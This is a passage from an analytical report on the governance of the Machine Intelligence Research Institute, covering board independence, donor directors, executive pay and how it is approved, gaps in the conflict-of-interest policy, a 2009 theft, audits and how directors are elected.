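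In 2023, MIRI hired two senior managers, Lisa Thiergart to run research and Duleba to run communications. Thiergart soon disagreed with the new strategy, which put policy and communications ahead of research, and Bourgon published her dissent as a footnote to the strategy. Thiergart accepted that public communication could help in the short term, but thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long term. She also wanted MIRI to replace philosophical arguments aimed at the public with stronger technical arguments aimed at regulators, government scientists and decision makers in AI companies.

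This is the clearest published example of how Bourgon handled a disagreement with a senior colleague. He kept to his strategy and let readers see the objection. Thiergart also got part of what she wanted when, in February 2024, she founded a technical governance team to study how governments could regulate AI and verify international agreements about it. Four months earlier, Duleba had told readers of the announcement that MIRI was unlikely to set up a whole policy division.

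Neither manager appears on MIRI's team page as of May 2026. The governance team's page lists Thiergart as "Former Research Lead", along with three researchers and no current lead. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart*, she spent two years at MIRI before joining that institute to direct a task force on protecting AI laboratories, which puts her departure around the middle of 2025. Her reasons are not public, and her dissent came too long before she left to be good evidence of them.

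MIRI's short staff biography *Gretta Duleba* describes her as its former full-time communications manager and now Yudkowsky's executive assistant, who also helps with special projects. Her old work seems to have passed to more than one person, since by May 2026 MIRI had a "Core Communications Manager", Donald Gauvreau, and a "Head of Outreach", Harlan Stewart. MIRI had also dropped the "Staff Management" heading that covered Thiergart and Duleba on its older team page, so Bourgon may now supervise more of the staff directly.

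Yudkowsky is probably still chair, although the website does not say so. The May 2026 page calls him "Co-Founder", even in its list of the board, and so does MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his biography as it stood in August 2026. But MIRI was already using that label in December 2024, and its tax return for that year, signed in November 2025, lists him as "Chair, Head Researcher", so the label doesn't mean that he gave up the post. The May 2026 page also doesn't identify anyone else as chair.

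## How independent the board is and what its rules require

The three outside directors can act as a check on MIRI's chair and chief executive only if they are independent of both. US charities report each year how many of their directors are independent, as defined by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority.

### The test of independence

A director must meet four conditions, according to Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Independent Voting Members of the Board* (2025). In outline, they are:

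1. Neither the charity nor any related organisation paid the director as an officer or employee.
2. Neither paid the director more than $10,000 as an independent contractor. Reimbursed expenses and reasonable fees for serving on the board don't count towards this limit.
3. Neither the director nor a family member had dealings with the charity that it must report on Schedule L, the part of the return that covers transactions with insiders.
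4. Neither had dealings of that kind and size with a related organisation.

*Tax Brief*, a guide for boards reviewing their tax returns, points out that a single transaction on Schedule L is enough to disqualify a director from counting as independent.

For 2024 MIRI reported five voting directors, three of them independent. The return gives only the number of independent directors, but they are almost certainly Borgeson, Evans and Salamon, because the other two, Yudkowsky and Soares, drew salaries and cannot qualify. MIRI paid those three nothing. The return also seems to have no Schedule L, which suggests that MIRI had no reportable dealings with them or their families.

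Borgeson's post as secretary doesn't affect his independence because it is unpaid. Salamon's old job at SIAI doesn't affect hers because the independence test covers only the tax year in question. Rintjema, the treasurer, would fail the test if he joined the board, because MIRI paid $117,221 for his services as a contractor in 2024.

The independence test covers money and family, but not friendship, shared beliefs or long service together. By 2026, Yudkowsky had served on the board with Evans for at least twelve years, with Salamon for about eleven and with Borgeson for about eight. They may be willing to overrule him, but the count of three independent directors isn't evidence that they are.

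The 2024 return is the latest available. MIRI signed it on 7 November 2025, close to the extended deadline, so it may have filed its 2025 return only recently.

### Directors who are also donors

Two of the three independent directors have given MIRI a lot of money. As of 30 April 2026, MIRI's *Top Contributors* credited Evans with $639,196 and Borgeson with $510,492. These lifetime totals include "matching funds leveraged", so the two men may have given somewhat less themselves. Salamon is not on the list, which covers people who have given at least $5,000 and want recognition.

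None of the four conditions concerns gifts to the charity, so a director can donate any amount and still count as independent. The test is meant to identify directors who might be lenient with management because they receive money from the charity, whereas a donor gives money to it.

There is a good case for having donors on the board. They have paid for some of the work, so they have a reason to care whether MIRI wastes the money. They don't need a salary from MIRI, and they can stop giving if the staff ignore them. SIAI's history supports this, since major donors held most of the seats on the board that supervised it so closely in 2011. Co-funding the matching drive with Tallinn also gave Evans a personal interest in how SIAI used the proceeds.

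People who give half a million dollars to a charity as unusual as MIRI already believe in it, and many of them found it through Yudkowsky's writing. After giving so much, they may find it hard to conclude that its strategy is wrong. Their standing with the charity also rests partly on their gifts, which don't show skill at oversight. Staff who hope for another gift from a director may hesitate to disagree with that director.

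That last worry is fairly small at MIRI. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, has given $15.9 million, and the two directors' combined donations of about $1.15 million would have covered less than two months of spending in 2025. It could matter more in a year with few donations, such as 2024, when MIRI received $595,907 in gifts and grants, less than Evans has given in total.

Donor directors are probably better at catching waste and self-dealing than at questioning MIRI's basic aims. If the board wanted more scrutiny of those aims, it would need at least one director from outside MIRI's circle of supporters.

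### How MIRI sets pay

Yudkowsky has had a conflict of interest for most of the charity's life, as both an officer and a paid worker. According to Reinhart, when SIAI paid him through research grants in its early years, it noted in its tax returns that no public funds went into them, because he was an officer.

In its 2024 return, MIRI described how its board currently decides the pay of officers and directors. The board receives reports that include industry salary data. The directors then discuss the pay, vote, and reach a consensus. Anyone with a conflict of interest declares it and stays out of the discussion and the vote.

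MIRI's description of how it sets pay closely follows what the IRS asks about on the form: approval by people without a conflict, data on comparable pay, and records made at the time. If a charity does all three, the IRS must presume that the pay is reasonable unless it can show otherwise. The IRS also asks charities to state which posts the process covered and when they last used it for each person, but MIRI's description omits both.

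ProPublica's data show how pay changed over five years, not counting benefits:

| Year | Yudkowsky | Soares | Bourgon | Highest-paid other employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $149,829 | $129,935 | $99,896 | $399,839 (Edward Kmett) |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $108,186 | $599,902 (Edward Kmett) |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $146,510 | $277,830 (Scott Worley) |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $149,883 | $239,954 (Benya Fallenstein) |
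| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $241,531 | $296,735 (Scott Garrabrant) |

Yudkowsky's pay grew by about 8% a year from 2014 to 2022, then tripled in 2023, the year he became chair. It was higher still in 2024, so the increase was not due to the timing of payments. He had blamed timing for his 2009 figure, which he said looked too high because a payroll company had paid him a month early.

In its 2024 return, MIRI did not explain the increase or name the organisations it used for comparison. It may have had good reasons for the increase. Kmett, a researcher with no seat on the board, earned almost exactly the same amount in 2021, so MIRI had already shown that it would pay about $600,000 for someone it particularly wanted. That year Kmett earned 3.6 times as much as Yudkowsky, the founder, and two other employees also earned more than him. The directors may have decided that they had underpaid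 Yudkowsky for years.

Kmett's salary is still an imperfect comparison. An ordinary employee negotiates with managers who can walk away, whereas Yudkowsky is the founder and chairs the board that approves his pay. He now earns about two and a half times as much as Bourgon, who runs the organisation. His 2024 salary was 9% of MIRI's spending and slightly more than all the gifts and grants it received that year, at a time when it was living off its reserves. (His share of spending was higher in 2014, at 11%, but MIRI was then a much smaller organisation.)

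The IRS wants pay data on similarly qualified people in comparable jobs at similar organisations, but hardly anyone has a job like Yudkowsky's. He is very well paid compared with the heads of charities of MIRI's size, though not compared with senior researchers at the leading AI companies.

### Who can vote on pay

The IRS defines a conflict of interest over pay broadly. The definition covers the person being paid, anyone who works under that person, anyone whose own pay that person approves, and directors who approve benefits for each other.

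When the board sets Yudkowsky's pay, Yudkowsky must therefore withdraw. Soares should too, unless Yudkowsky has no say in Soares's pay. Both men also have a conflict when the board sets Bourgon's pay, because they are employees and Bourgon is the chief executive.

In each case that leaves Borgeson, Evans and Salamon. If three directors are enough for a valid meeting, any two of them could approve a salary of $600,000. MIRI did not report who withdrew or how the others voted, though its description suggests the three agreed.

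The process probably kept Yudkowsky from voting on his own pay. It doesn't show how hard the other three directors questioned the figure, and their long association with him might have made them less willing to challenge it. MIRI could answer most of these doubts by publishing its reasons and the comparisons it used.

Individual salaries for 2025 will appear in that year's return. MIRI's audited accounts give only the total, which fell from $4.31 million to $3.86 million.

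### A conflict of interest, step by step

MIRI's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers directors, officers and any employee who can influence what MIRI does. Its definition of a conflict is broader than the IRS's, which is limited to financial benefit, and includes dealings with friends, donors and "affinity organizations". The policy also directs people to refuse gifts worth $50 or more. Including friends could matter a good deal in a field as small as AI safety, where many people know each other, for example when someone with a research budget wants to fund a friend's work.

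Suppose, as an invented example, that an outside director owns shares in a software company and MIRI is thinking of buying its product. The policy requires the following:

1. The director tells the chair, Yudkowsky, before MIRI completes the purchase.
2. Yudkowsky brings the matter to the board.
3. The board decides whether there is a real conflict. A tiny shareholding might not be one.
4. If there is, the director takes no part in approving the purchase.
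5. MIRI gets a competing bid or a comparable valuation.
6. The board approves the purchase only if it finds the terms fair and the deal in MIRI's best interest.

With one outside director excluded, four votes remain, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold half of them. Together they could block the purchase, or they could approve it with one other director's support. Excluding a director removes a biased vote, but on a board of five it can also give staff a larger share of the votes.

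Under the policy, an employee with a conflict of interest should report it to the "Executive Director", who should report their own conflicts to the chair. Nobody at MIRI has held the title of executive director since 2023, so employees would presumably go to Bourgon.

The policy refers conflicts involving the chair to the "board vice-chair", but neither the 2024 return nor the team page lists one. This mattered less when Evans was chair, because he was unpaid. Yudkowsky is on the payroll and has had a research budget, so conflicts are more likely to arise. He could tell an outside director about a conflict, and the board would still have to decide the matter, but the policy gives no workable instruction for reporting it.

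MIRI also seems never to have finished adapting the policy from a template. The phrase "board or a duly constituted committee thereof" appears five times, still in the square brackets that show where a charity should choose one or the other. MIRI reported for 2024 that no committee had authority to act for the board, so "board" is the only option that fits.

MIRI's reported practice is stricter in one respect than its written policy, which excludes a conflicted person only from approving a transaction. MIRI reported on its return that people also withdraw from the discussion of pay, and that the board checks compliance with the policy every year. MIRI could quickly update the text by replacing "Executive Director" with "chief executive" and naming an outside director to receive the chair's disclosures.

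### The theft of 2009

The $118,803 theft that SIAI discovered in November 2009 equaled 18% of its 2010 spending. The IRS now asks charities to report any theft that exceeds the lowest of $250,000, 5% of their assets, or 5% of their receipts. Based on SIAI's assets at the end of 2010, the threshold would have been about $23,000.

Accounts differ on who took the money. In its return for 2009, as quoted by Timelines, SIAI blamed "a contractor". Muehlhauser wrote in July 2012 that two former employees had taken it. SIAI may have known of only one person when it filled in the form, or one of the two may have worked as a contractor. Muehlhauser's account is probably more reliable on the number, since by then SIAI had won court judgments requiring both people to repay the full amount. It had recovered several thousand dollars by that point. How much it eventually got back is unclear.

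SIAI made Amy Willey its chief compliance officer after she uncovered the theft, and she left around the end of 2012. The returns from 2014 onward list no compliance officer, so the operations and finance staff have probably taken over the work.

### Audits and public records

MIRI lists outside accountants' reviews of its accounts for 2012 to 2015 and full audits from 2016. In a review, an accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't make sense. An auditor also checks the figures against evidence such as invoices and bank records. MIRI may have switched to audits because California requires them once a charity's annual revenue reaches $2 million, which MIRI's first did in 2016.

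MIRI's auditors gave unmodified opinions on its accounts for 2023, 2024 and 2025, meaning that they found the accounts fair in all important respects. The 2023 opinion is reported in MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025). The notes to the 2025 accounts mention no transactions with directors.

A clean audit opinion is good evidence that the money went where MIRI reported, but it is no evidence that a salary was sensible. The auditors also state that they give no opinion on how well MIRI's internal controls work. They must tell the board about certain problems they find with those controls, but MIRI doesn't publish these messages.

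The annual return gets a lighter check. According to MIRI, the chief executive's team and other managers review a draft before filing. MIRI doesn't mention the outside directors, though they may see the draft too. The review seems to have missed at least one error in 2024, when the return gave Soares's benefits as $10,635 in one table and $30,635 in another.

MIRI publishes more than it has to. Its website has included returns back to 2000, its accounts, a list of donors, and policies on subjects such as pay, whistleblowing and keeping documents. Neither version of its transparency page lists the bylaws or the minutes of board meetings. Minutes almost certainly exist, because a charity that doesn't record its board meetings must explain why in its return, and MIRI gave no explanation.

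### How directors reach the board

MIRI's board most likely elects its own members, though the public documents don't directly describe how directors are elected. A charity must give details on its return if it has members who take part in its governance, or if anyone other than the board can appoint directors or veto the board's decisions. MIRI gave no such details on its 2024 return.

This arrangement is common among charities, and it protects the mission from outsiders who might want to change it. It also prevents donors and staff from voting out a director who does the job badly. If the two staff directors can vote on appointments, they help choose the people who supervise them.

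It isn't clear whether directors serve fixed terms. The board's membership has changed little, which could mean that directors serve indefinitely or that the board keeps re-electing them.

The bylaws would normally settle both questions. According to the IRS, federal law requires a charity to make its bylaws public only if they were part of a document that is itself public, such as its application for tax exemption. SIAI must have filed that application by early 2001, and would normally have included its original bylaws. MIRI has to show the application to anyone who asks. The board may have amended the bylaws since then, but MIRI stated in its 2024 return that its documents are available on request, so a reader could also ask for the current version.
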